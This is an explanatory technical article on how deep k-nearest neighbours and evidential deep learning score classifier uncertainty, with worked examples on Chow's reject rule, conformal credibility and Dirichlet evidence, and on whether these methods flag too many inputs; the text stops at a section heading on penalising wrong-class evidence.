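# Deep k-nearest neighbours and evidential deep learning: how they measure uncertainty, and whether they flag too many inputs

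## Flagging uncertain inputs and what over-conservative means

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or passages of text, into a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple calculations. A computer adjusts the settings of these calculations until the outputs match the labels on a large set of training examples. An ordinary classifier always gives an answer, so a network that has learned only the ten digits will return a digit for a photograph of a dog.

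Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), which Papernot and McDaniel introduced in 2018, compares a neural network's internal calculations on a new input with those on the training examples. Evidential deep learning (EDL), which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class. Both methods give the user a number for how uncertain the network's answer is, and the user can decline to use the answer when the uncertainty is too high. Whether the methods lead users to decline too often depends a good deal on what "too often" means.

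### Softmax confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit is the answer. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax values are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People usually read the largest value, here 0.67, as the classifier's confidence, or even as the probability that the answer is right.

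The formula gives reason to doubt that reading, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same top value as 2, 1 and 0, which is 0.67, so the softmax value does not show that every class scored badly. The output also has no entry for "none of these". Larger differences raise the top value, and multiplying 2, 1 and 0 by ten raises it to 0.99995.

Unfamiliar inputs can stretch the logits in this way. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) showed that the confidence of such networks can rise arbitrarily high far from the training set. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) states the result as a limit, in which the softmax value of one class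 tends to 1 as an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so the logits grow in proportion to distance once an input is far enough out, and the gaps between them grow too.

How much this explains real failures is disputed. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that scaling up an input is an odd model of unfamiliarity, since a handwritten digit with brighter pixels is still a digit. It argues that a deep network's confidence depends on how strongly the features of the training classes appear in the last layer and how familiar their combination is. A strange picture may show few of those features and so get low confidence.

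Softmax confidence sometimes stays high on inputs unlike the training data. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst gave images of the letters A to J to a network trained on handwritten digits, and softmax confidence was medium to high on a large share of them. A network trained on house numbers gave fairly high confidence on many photographs of objects. The post argues for DkNN, which Papernot co-invented, but Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) still give overconfidence on unseen inputs as the reason for proposing a new method in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the classifier err, are a worse problem because the attacker can often choose the softmax confidence of the wrong answer too, as Papernot and Frosst point out.

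Softmax confidence carries some information about unfamiliar inputs, but high confidence on such an input does not reliably indicate that the answer is right.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how to count flags

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data itself. A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 stays ambiguous however many digits the network is trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little relevant training data, and more such data reduces it. The extreme case is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, a type of input absent from the training data, like the letters above.

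Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, match each kind of uncertainty with a reason to withhold an answer. They pair aleatoric uncertainty with ambiguity, where an input lies near the boundary between classes, and epistemic uncertainty with novelty, where an input is far from the training data. The match is imperfect because Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, also count as ambiguous the inputs that a model gets wrong because it is too simple, such as when it draws a straight boundary between classes that a curve separates. Ruggieri and Pugnana treat the choice of model as a source of epistemic uncertainty.

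Flagging an input means marking it as too uncertain for anyone to act on the model's answer. Much of the literature calls this "rejecting" or "abstaining". A doctor may then review a flagged scan, or a second model may take over. The system gives each input a confidence score and flags those that score below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it doesn't flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of correctly classified ordinary inputs it flags. Users commonly set the threshold using a calibration set, which is labelled data kept out of training. For 90% coverage, they set it at the tenth percentile of the confidence scores on that set.

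Coverage limits how low the false-alarm rate can be. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real scores with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of ordinary inputs right. At 95% coverage, the ideal score flags every error and raises no false alarms. At 80% coverage, it must flag 20% of inputs, but only 5% are wrong, so it also flags 15 of every 95 right answers, a false-alarm rate of about 16%, and real scores do worse.

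### Chow's rule

The standard way to decide how many inputs to flag goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It needs only two losses, L for acting on a wrong answer and c for flagging an input. A right answer incurs no loss. Let p be the true probability that the model's answer to a given input is right.

Acting on the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Flagging costs c whether or not the answer was right. Flagging is therefore cheaper exactly when

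(1 − p) × L > c, that is, when 1 − p > c/L.

The total loss is a sum over inputs, and a decision about one input does not affect the loss on another, so choosing the option with the smaller loss for each input also minimises the total. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that either choice is optimal when (1 − p) × L equals c. If L is no greater than c, (1 − p) × L can never exceed c, so the best policy is to flag nothing.

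If a mistake is twice as bad as a flag (L/c = 2), the rule flags an input when p is below 0.5. The cut-off rises to 0.9 at L/c = 10 and 0.99 at L/c = 100. If there are only two classes and the input certainly belongs to one of them, the more probable class has p of at least 0.5, so the rule flags nothing when L/c is 2 or less. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore require the penalty for a flag to be less than half the penalty for an error. An OOD input that belongs to none of the classes has p = 0, so the rule flags it whenever L exceeds c.

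The weak point of Chow's rule is that p can't be observed. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities it uses contain errors. But the probabilities don't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with two classes and c/L = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. Franc and colleagues show that a score is sufficient if it ranks inputs correctly by expected loss and the user chooses the right threshold. They also show that the same kind of rule results when the user sets no costs and instead wants the highest coverage at a given error rate or the lowest error rate at a given coverage.

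### Three complaints under one word

People who call a method over-conservative may mean that it is underconfident, so that it reports a lower probability of being right than its actual share of right answers. They may also mean that its false-alarm rate is high at the usual threshold, or that it flags more inputs than would minimise expected cost at the stated L and c. Only the last of these shows that the user made worse decisions, so "over-conservative" is best kept for that meaning.

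A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 ordinary inputs, of which 800 are clear and 200 are ambiguous. On the clear inputs, its confidence is 0.85 and it is right 99.5% of the time, so it makes 4 mistakes. On the ambiguous inputs, its confidence is 0.55 and it is right 70% of the time, so it makes 60 mistakes. It is underconfident on both groups. Suppose also that each flag incurs a loss of 1.

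| Rule | Inputs flagged | False-alarm rate | Total cost, L = 2 | Total cost, L = 10 | Total cost, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag below 0.9 | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flag below 0.7 | 200 | 15% | 208 | 240 | 600 |
| Never flag | 0 | 0% | 128 | 640 | 6,400 |

At L = 10, a user who takes the reported confidence at face value will apply Chow's cut-off of 0.9 and flag everything, for a total loss of 1,000. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 reduces the loss to 240. No rule based on these scores can do better, because flagging a clear input would replace an expected loss of 0.05 with a loss of 1, and acting on a murky one would replace a loss of 1 with an expected loss of 3. The classifier is still as underconfident as before, but this no longer adds to the user's loss. The 15% false-alarm rate is not a fault at L = 10 either, because flagging the murky inputs lowers the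 expected loss. At L = 2, the same threshold gives a loss of 208, compared with 128 for never flagging, so the rule is over-conservative even though the classifier has not changed.

In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove for yes-or-no outcomes that if a correction to a score never reverses the order of two inputs, every threshold on the corrected score has an equivalent threshold on the original. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) makes the same point about the curve of error rate against coverage, which does not change when a correction strictly preserves the order. Temperature scaling, the most popular correction, divides all the logits by one number and can slightly reorder inputs when there are more than two classes. When Rabanser and Papernot tried it on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the reported confidence became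 more accurate, but the trade-off between accuracy and coverage hardly changed.

If a score doesn't separate good answers from bad, no threshold on it will either. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a simple example. Two kinds of input are equally common, and the true label is "yes" for 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, but every input gets a score of 0.5. The score is perfectly calibrated because half of all the labels are "yes". But since every input has the same score, any threshold flags either all of them or none.

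Suppose 100 OOD inputs also get a confidence of 0.85, like the 800 clear inputs. Of the 900 answers with that score, 796 are then right, or 88%, which is below the cut-off of 0.9 for L = 10. Acting on all of them would give a total loss of 1,040, while flagging them all would give 900. Those flags would look wasteful in a test on ordinary data alone, so whether a method flags too many inputs depends on how many OOD inputs the system will receive.

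### The claim and what would count as evidence

The claim to test is that DkNN and EDL are over-conservative, especially when mistakes do little harm, meaning L/c is small. It does not come from the papers that introduced the methods.

Part of the claim that these methods flag too many inputs is true of every method. Once L drops to c or below, the right number of flags is zero, so any fixed threshold that produces flags produces too many. A user who can adjust the threshold can always turn flagging off and do as well as a plain classifier of the same accuracy. That accuracy may differ from the original network's, because DkNN sometimes picks a different label from the network underneath it and EDL changes how the network learns. The remaining questions are whether the thresholds people actually use are too strict when mistakes do little harm, and whether, even with the threshold adjusted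 to L and c, the method flags more good answers than a simpler score, such as softmax confidence, to avoid the same errors.

The best evidence that DkNN or EDL flags too many inputs would be an experiment with stated costs in which the method has a higher total cost than a simpler rule on the same inputs, and the excess comes from flagging right answers. A high false-alarm rate at a recommended threshold is weaker evidence and applies only to that threshold. An equal or lower total cost at small L/c would count against the claim, as would an excess cost that comes from wrong answers the method failed to flag. Papers often report AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random bad input as more uncertain than a random good one. AUROC measures how well a score orders inputs, but it cannot show that a method flags too many of them because it does not involve a threshold.

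There is some reason to suspect that EDL flags too many inputs. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* cites work by Bengs and colleagues in which the epistemic uncertainty that such methods learn does not vanish even with infinite data. This finding concerns the size of the reported uncertainty, and if the excess is the same for every input, shifting the threshold corrects for it. The excess does lasting harm only if it changes how inputs rank by uncertainty.

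DkNN and EDL belong in the same report because they address the same weakness of softmax confidence in different ways. DkNN compares inputs with stored training examples using an already trained network, while EDL changes how the network is trained. If both flag too many inputs, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as how users set thresholds. A problem in only one of them would suggest that its mechanism is at fault.

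## How deep k-nearest neighbours scores an input

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier gives a new input the most common label among the k training examples most like it. Anyone can check the answer by looking at those examples. The method's weak point is how it measures likeness, because two photographs of the same road sign, taken at noon and at dusk, differ at almost every pixel. Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), introduced by Papernot and McDaniel (2018) in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, measures likeness inside a trained neural network, where training has removed much of the variation that doesn't matter to the task. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, classified 95.74% of test images correctly using nearest neighbours on raw pixels and 98.83% using their own implementation of DkNN.

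### Finding neighbours at every layer

DkNN starts from a network trained in the usual way and leaves it unchanged. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation. In an image network, the early layers pick out edges and colours, and the last layer gives one score per class. The user runs every training example through the network once and stores each layer's representation with the example's label.

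When a new input arrives, DkNN runs it through the same network. At each layer it then looks for the k training examples whose stored representations are most similar to the new one. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two representations u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Sitawarin and Wagner note that cosine distance is equivalent to straight-line distance when every representation has length 1. The squared straight-line distance is then 2 − 2cos(u, v), so both measures pick the same neighbours.

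Comparing the new input with every stored representation would be slow, so Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar representations in the same bucket. DkNN compares the new input only with training examples that share a bucket with it. The search is approximate because a true neighbour can be in a different bucket.

With l layers, the search returns l × k labels. One training example can contribute several of them if it is close to the input at several layers.

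### From disagreeing labels to credibility

For each class j, DkNN counts the neighbours that have some other label. This count is the nonconformity score:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|

Ω_λ is the collection of k labels found at layer λ, repeats included, and the sum runs over all l layers. The score is 0 if every neighbour has label j and l × k if none does. The class with the most neighbours across all layers therefore has the lowest score. The score ignores how close each neighbour is, so a near-copy of the input counts as much as a training example that is unlike the input but still among its k nearest.

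A score of 30 means little by itself, because it might be typical of a hard dataset and very unusual for an easy one. DkNN interprets the score using conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare how odd a new input looks with how odd earlier labelled inputs looked. The original form of conformal prediction retrains the classifier for every test input, which would take far too much computation with a neural network. Inductive conformal prediction trains the classifier once and uses a calibration set for the comparison.

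DkNN computes the nonconformity score of each calibration example for its true label and keeps the results in a list A. If the calibration examples were also training examples, each one would turn up among its own neighbours and look more typical than any new input could. The p-value of label j for a new input x is the share of calibration scores at least as large as the input's own:

p_j(x) = |{α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j)}| / |A|

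If this is 0.02, only 2% of the calibration examples had at least as many differently labelled neighbours as the new input would have if its label were j.

DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value and reports that p-value as the credibility of the prediction. It also reports a confidence, which is 1 minus the second-largest p-value. The user has to choose the credibility threshold below which an input is flagged. Papernot and Frosst want a threshold high enough to catch outliers and low enough to limit the number of legitimate inputs flagged.

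### A worked example

Suppose a network has two layers and three classes, and k = 5. Nine of a new input's ten neighbours have label A, and one has label B. The calibration set has ten examples, with scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9.

| Label | Neighbours with this label | Nonconformity score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
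| B | 1 | 9 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The prediction is A, with a credibility of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9. One of the ten neighbours disagrees with the label, which lowers the credibility from 1 to 0.6 because four of the ten calibration examples had no disagreeing neighbours. On a harder task, with calibration scores of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, the same ten neighbours would have given a credibility of 1.

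Credibility is therefore a rank among the calibration examples, not an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. A user who treated 0.6 as that probability in Chow's rule would flag this input whenever L/c was above 2.5, but the calculation does not show that 40% of such answers are wrong. A threshold on the rank roughly caps the share of ordinary inputs that can fall below it.

*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018), which applies DkNN to text, skips the calibration step. Its "conformity" score is the share of neighbours that belong to the predicted class, 0.9 in the example. It also labels the stored examples with the network's predictions. When both methods use the same stored labels and predicted class, an input with higher conformity never has lower credibility. So if DkNN still flags the wrong inputs after the user has tuned the threshold to L and c,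 the problem is in the neighbour count, and a better calibration set will not fix it.

Confidence can be high even when the training data supports no label well. Suppose the ten neighbours split four, three and three. The scores are then 6, 7 and 7. Only one calibration score, the 9, is at least that large, so all three labels have a p-value of 0.1. Credibility falls to 0.1, but confidence stays at 0.9 because confidence depends only on how poorly the training data supports the runner-up. An input that resembles nothing in the training data can easily get a confidence near 1. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on a large majority of inputs and relied mainly on credibility in their experiments. They add that two labels seldom have identical p-values in practice.

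Someone who reviews a flagged input can also look at its neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel did this with a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an image network had labelled "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class all showed basketball players with a ball in the air that looked much like the football. When they cropped the ball out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours became images of tennis players, mostly in white and on grass. They concluded that the ball had probably contributed to the first prediction. If such evidence speeds up a review, it lowers the flag cost c, which justifies more flags.

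### One label with a score, or a set of labels

Standard conformal prediction outputs a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true label. DkNN uses methods from conformal prediction but outputs one label and a score. *DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build a label set. The user picks an error rate ε, sorts the n calibration scores from smallest to largest, and uses the score in position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. The set contains every label whose score is no larger than the cut-off.

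The guarantee requires the new input and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. If they are, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. Researchers in conformal prediction call this probability "coverage", but it differs from the share of inputs that are not flagged.

In the worked example, an error rate of 0.2 gives position 9, a cut-off of 5 and the set {A}. An error rate of 0.1 gives position 10, a cut-off of 9 and the set {A, B}. An error rate of 0.05 gives position 11, but there are only ten scores, so the only safe set is all three labels.

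OOD inputs break the exchangeability condition, so the guarantee does not apply to them. When even the best label has a very low p-value, DkNN treats this as a sign that the input came from a different source than the calibration data.

The n + 1 in the recipe counts the new input along with the calibration examples. The corresponding p-value adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator, which would give 0.64, 0.18 and 0.09 for A, B and C. Papernot and McDaniel's formula omits this correction. The correction changes the p-values noticeably with ten calibration examples, but with 750 it changes them by at most 1/751, too little to affect flagging in practice.

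Feng and colleagues also used a one-layer version of DkNN's score to build label sets. They tested it on eleven image datasets with k = 75, using representations from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the true label 93.6% of the time and held 4.26 labels on average. The method with the smallest sets in the comparison used the classifier's own class scores. Its sets held 2.21 labels on average and contained the true label 90.4% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was 85.6% in both cases.

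Ties may account for part of the gap. DkNN's score is a whole number, so many calibration examples share the same value and the cut-off admits all of them together. Feng and colleagues warn of this effect in their own neighbour score and add a small random number to break the ties. However, at a 95% target, DkNN's larger sets came closest of nine methods, on average, to meeting the target within each class. Returning a set of four labels is cautious, but it is not the same as flagging the input, and the experiment did not penalise errors or large sets. The experiment gives a reason to suspect that neighbour counts are a coarse score, but it does not show that DkNN flags too many inputs.

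### The original setup and its accuracy

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on three image datasets. MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) have ten classes each, and GTSRB (traffic signs) has 43. Their networks had three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by one or two layers that combine the results. They chose k = 75 and the size of the calibration set by trying a grid of values, and took the calibration examples from the test data.

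| Dataset | Calibration examples | Network accuracy | DkNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 750 | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | 750 | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB | 850 | 93.4% | 93.6% |

DkNN and the network can give different answers because DkNN's prediction comes from the neighbours at every layer, while the network's comes from the last layer alone. Papernot and Frosst say that the answers typically differ where the network was wrong or uncertain. Using DkNN changed overall accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points in either direction. Sitawarin and Wagner found a slightly larger loss when they rebuilt the MNIST experiment with the same network design, k = 75 and 750 calibration images. Their network classified 99.24% of the remaining 9,250 test images correctly, against 98.83% for DkNN, a difference of about 38 images.

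A comparison of DkNN's credibility with the same network's softmax confidence therefore starts from nearly equal error rates, so any large difference in total cost must come from which inputs each score flags.

### Memory, layers and the choice of k

DkNN has to keep the training data's representations in order to score new inputs. Papernot and McDaniel give no memory or timing figures, but the layer sizes in their appendix allow an estimate of the memory needed. For one MNIST image, the four layers output 12,544, 3,200, 128 and 10 numbers. At four bytes per number, storing these outputs for 60,000 training images takes about 3.8 gigabytes. The network has about 710,000 parameters, which fit in less than 3 megabytes.

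Searching all of that store would take about 950 million multiplications per test image, more than a hundred times as many as the network needs to classify it. Hashing avoids most of these multiplications, but the numbers must still be stored. The first layer accounts for 79% of them, so leaving it out would save the most memory.

Papernot and McDaniel use neighbours from every layer because these can reveal a conflict between layers. The early layers often still place an adversarial example near training examples of the correct class, and only the later layers move it towards the wrong one.

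The early layers also add disagreement on ordinary inputs, because images from different classes can share edges and colours. In the GTSRB experiment, unaltered images had neighbours with a wider mix of labels in the early layers than in the late ones. DkNN gives every layer the same weight in the sum. The calibration set corrects for the usual amount of early-layer disagreement, but not for variation between inputs that is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Sitawarin and Wagner list the choice of layers as a question for future work.

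Choosing k involves a similar compromise. With one layer and k = 5, there are only six possible scores, so many inputs tie. A large k can include examples that aren't really similar to the input. If a class has only 50 training examples and k is 75, at least 25 neighbours at each layer must have a different label. Over four layers, the score is then at least 100 out of 300. Because the calibration set pools all the classes, inputs from the rare class would get low credibility however clear they were, and a user could easily mistake this for real doubt.

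### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a simpler score that ignores the neighbours' labels and uses only one layer. They take the representation z from the layer just before the class scores, scale it to length 1, and measure the straight-line distance to the k-th nearest training example, z₍ₖ₎:

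r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The network still supplies the label, and the system flags the input if r_k is above a threshold. Users typically choose the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, so the method flags about 5% of them by design. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet (more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

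The method needs the scaling step because ordinary images tend to have longer representations than OOD images, so the raw distances between ordinary images can also be large. In the ImageNet experiment, with a network trained to pull images of the same class together, nearly all the OOD images passed as ordinary without scaling, and about 38% passed with it. With standard training, 55% passed, compared with 67% for softmax confidence.

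Storage is also much less of a problem. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and reduced k in proportion, from 1,000 to 10, the share of undetected OOD images rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. The time per image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for softmax confidence.

Scoring by distance instead of by labels changes which inputs are flagged. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may lie close to many training examples, about half of them 4s and half 9s. DkNN gives it low credibility, but Sun and colleagues' distance score does not flag it because its k-th neighbour is close. A strange image may lie far from all the training data while its nearest neighbours happen to be 4s at every layer. DkNN then gives it full credibility, but the distance score flags it. DkNN's score therefore mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and can miss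 some of the latter, while the distance score targets only epistemic uncertainty. A user concerned only with unfamiliar inputs would find many of DkNN's flags on ambiguous inputs unnecessary, though those flags may still prevent errors.

Sun and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using distance. If the k-th neighbour is close, the training data is dense around the input, so r_k can serve as an estimate of density. They assume that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ordinary data is sparse. Let e be the share of incoming inputs that are OOD, and let b be the probability of being ordinary that an input must reach to pass. Their theorem shows that passing inputs with an estimated probability of at least b is the same as passing those with r_k below a certain limit. Apart from quantities that don't depend on b or e, the limit is a root of

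(1 − b)(1 − e) / (b × e)

The limit shrinks as OOD inputs become more common or as the user demands more certainty. If acting on an OOD input were the only possible mistake, Chow's rule would set b at 1 − c/L, so the limit would be looser when mistakes do less harm. The usual 95% threshold does not depend on e, L or c, so it may be too strict where OOD inputs are rare and mistakes do little harm, and too loose in the opposite case.

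### Nearest neighbours in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use nearest-neighbour scores, often in the one-layer form. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses Sun and colleagues' distance and sets the threshold from a user-chosen false-alarm rate. Feng and colleagues reduced DkNN to a single layer when they compared it with newer methods in 2026.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides a guarantee for the distance to the single nearest neighbour without a separate calibration set. The method measures the distance from each stored point to its nearest neighbour and sets the threshold at a high value from that list. With 99 stored points, setting the threshold at the 95th smallest distance gives a new point from the same source at least a 95% chance of falling within it. The proof holds because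 adding the new point can only shorten the other points' nearest distances. When the guarantee is not exact, the method therefore flags fewer points than the user allowed for.

*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) includes a method called Deep EK-NN, which is intended to separate the two kinds of uncertainty that DkNN's count combines. It computes a score for each kind from the neighbours at the layer before the class scores. When epistemic uncertainty about an insect in a photograph is high, the paper's system collects more labelled examples like it. If aleatoric uncertainty is high after that, the system collects another type of data, first the place where the insect was found and then its DNA. Hoarau and colleagues left evidential deep learning out of their comparison because of growing criticism of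 how it estimates epistemic uncertainty.

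## How evidential deep learning scores an input

Unlike DkNN, evidential deep learning (EDL) takes its uncertainty score from the network's own output, which is an amount of evidence for each class. These amounts set the shape of a Dirichlet distribution. A fixed formula based on that distribution turns them into class probabilities and a separate uncertainty score, which is higher when there is less total evidence.

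### The Dirichlet distribution

With three classes A, B and C, each list of class probabilities that add up to 1 is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for the classes. Corner A is the list (1, 0, 0), the midpoint of the side between A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the centre gives each class one third. A softmax classifier outputs a single point for an input. A Dirichlet distribution spreads probability over the whole triangle, so it describes which lists are plausible for the input.

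One positive parameter per class, α₁ to α_K, sets the shape. The density at a list p is

p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1) / B(α)

where B(α) is the number that makes the total probability 1. If S is the sum of the parameters, the average probability of class k is α_k/S. For a given average, a larger S packs the distribution more tightly around it.

With Dirichlet parameters (1, 1, 1), the density is flat, so every list of class probabilities is equally plausible. With (10, 10, 10), the density peaks at the centre of the triangle, and only lists near the centre are plausible. The average is one third per class in both cases, so a softmax classifier would have to give the same output for both. The flat density suits an input unlike anything in the training data, while the peaked one suits an input that is ambiguous between the three classes.

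The parameters behave like counts. Suppose a bag holds balls of three colours, and every mix of colours is equally plausible at first, so the parameters start at (1, 1, 1). Each time someone draws a ball and puts it back, the parameter for its colour increases by 1. Nine draws of each colour therefore give (10, 10, 10). Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) derive this rule from Bayes' theorem in *Prior and Posterior Networks*.

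A new photograph has no such draws to count, so EDL trains a network to output numbers in place of the counts. Evidence of 40 for "dog" therefore doesn't mean the training set contained 40 similar dogs.

### Belief, vacuity and expected probability

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* takes its interpretation of the Dirichlet distribution from subjective logic, a way of reasoning with opinions that can be partly "I don't know". An opinion gives each class k a belief mass b_k and puts the remainder into an uncertainty mass u:

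b₁ + … + b_K + u = 1

Many later papers call u the vacuity. If e_k is the evidence for class k, which can't be negative, the other quantities follow:

- α_k = e_k + 1
- S = α₁ + … + α_K, which is the total evidence plus K
- b_k = e_k / S
- u = K / S
- expected probability of class k = α_k / S

The 1 in the first line is a convention. Subjective logic starts from a base rate for each class and a prior weight, which sets how much evidence it takes to move an opinion away from the base rates. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that EDL uses a base rate of 1/K for every class and a prior weight of K, so each class starts with 1/K × K = 1. The expected probability is then the belief mass plus an equal share of the vacuity, b_k + u/K.

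Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes, where one class has evidence of 40 and the others have none. S is then 50 and u is 0.2. The class with evidence has a belief mass of 0.8 and an expected probability of 41/50, or 0.82. Each of the other nine has an expected probability of 0.02. The table shows this case and three others.

| Evidence, ten classes | S | Belief in the top class | Vacuity u | Expected probability of the top class |
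|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 40 for one class | 50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 20 for each of two classes | 50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 400 for one class | 410 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Vacuity (u) depends only on the total evidence, so it is 0.2 whether the evidence of 40 supports one class or is split between two. A threshold on u would treat the two inputs alike, although the evidence clearly favours a single class in only one of them. A threshold on the expected probability would separate them, as would a threshold on entropy, which measures how evenly the expected probabilities are spread. Entropy is 38% of its maximum in the first case and 59% in the second. Sensoy and colleagues used entropy to compare EDL with other methods, because the other methods have no u. A result about "EDL's uncertainty" may therefore refer to either vacuity or entropy.

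Vacuity also depends on the number of classes, K. With 1,000 classes, the same evidence of 40 for one class gives a vacuity of 0.96 and an expected probability of only 0.04. Vacuity falls below 0.5 only when the total evidence exceeds K, so a threshold that suits a ten-class task can flag far too many inputs on a task with more classes, unless the network has learned to output proportionally more evidence.

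A user can also put the expected probability into Chow's rule. At 0.82, the rule flags the input when L/c is above 5.6. Because vacuity is shared equally among all the classes, the implied chance of error is at least u × (K − 1)/K, which is 0.18 here. Whether flagging at that point is wasteful depends on how often such answers are right. The formulas don't determine this, because it depends on how training sets the evidence.

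### From logits to evidence

An EDL network has the same layers as an ordinary classifier except at the end, where Sensoy and colleagues replaced softmax with a ReLU. A positive logit becomes an equal amount of evidence for its class, and a negative logit becomes zero evidence. The network predicts the class with the most evidence.

This change preserves information that softmax discards, so an EDL network's output can show that every class scored badly. With a ReLU, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give total evidence of 3 and a vacuity of 0.5. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 have the same softmax values but give no evidence and a vacuity of 1.

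If a positive logit instead grows as inputs get further from the training data, the evidence grows with it and u falls towards zero. Ulmer and colleagues warn that a flat distribution for every unfamiliar input is an ideal, and that ordinary training does not encourage it. A loss computed only on familiar examples constrains the evidence on unfamiliar ones indirectly at best.

### Fitting the label

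Training images have class labels but no labels for the correct amount of evidence, so the network has to learn that amount from the class labels. The loss, the number that training is designed to reduce, determines how it learns this.

Let y_k be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. A common loss for a single list of probabilities p is the squared error, the sum of (y_k − p_k)² over the classes. EDL averages this loss over all the lists in the triangle, weighted by the Dirichlet distribution. The average has an exact formula, so no sampling is necessary. Writing p̂_k for the expected probability of class k, it is

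Σ (y_k − p̂_k)² + Σ p̂_k(1 − p̂_k) / (S + 1)

The first sum measures how far the expected probabilities are from the label. In the ten-class example, if the class with evidence of 40 is correct, it contributes (1 − 0.82)² = 0.0324. The nine other classes contribute 0.02² = 0.0004 each, so the whole sum is 0.036.

The second sum is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which measures its spread. The top class has p̂(1 − p̂) = 0.1476 and each of the others has 0.0196. These add up to 0.324, and dividing by S + 1 = 51 gives about 0.006. The whole loss is about 0.042.

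The variance part pushes the network to output more evidence when its answer is right. Sensoy and colleagues prove that this part is smaller than the error part for every class, so fitting the label takes priority over reducing the variance. They also prove that the error part falls when the labelled class gains evidence, or when the wrong class with the most evidence loses some.

### Penalising evidence for wrong classes

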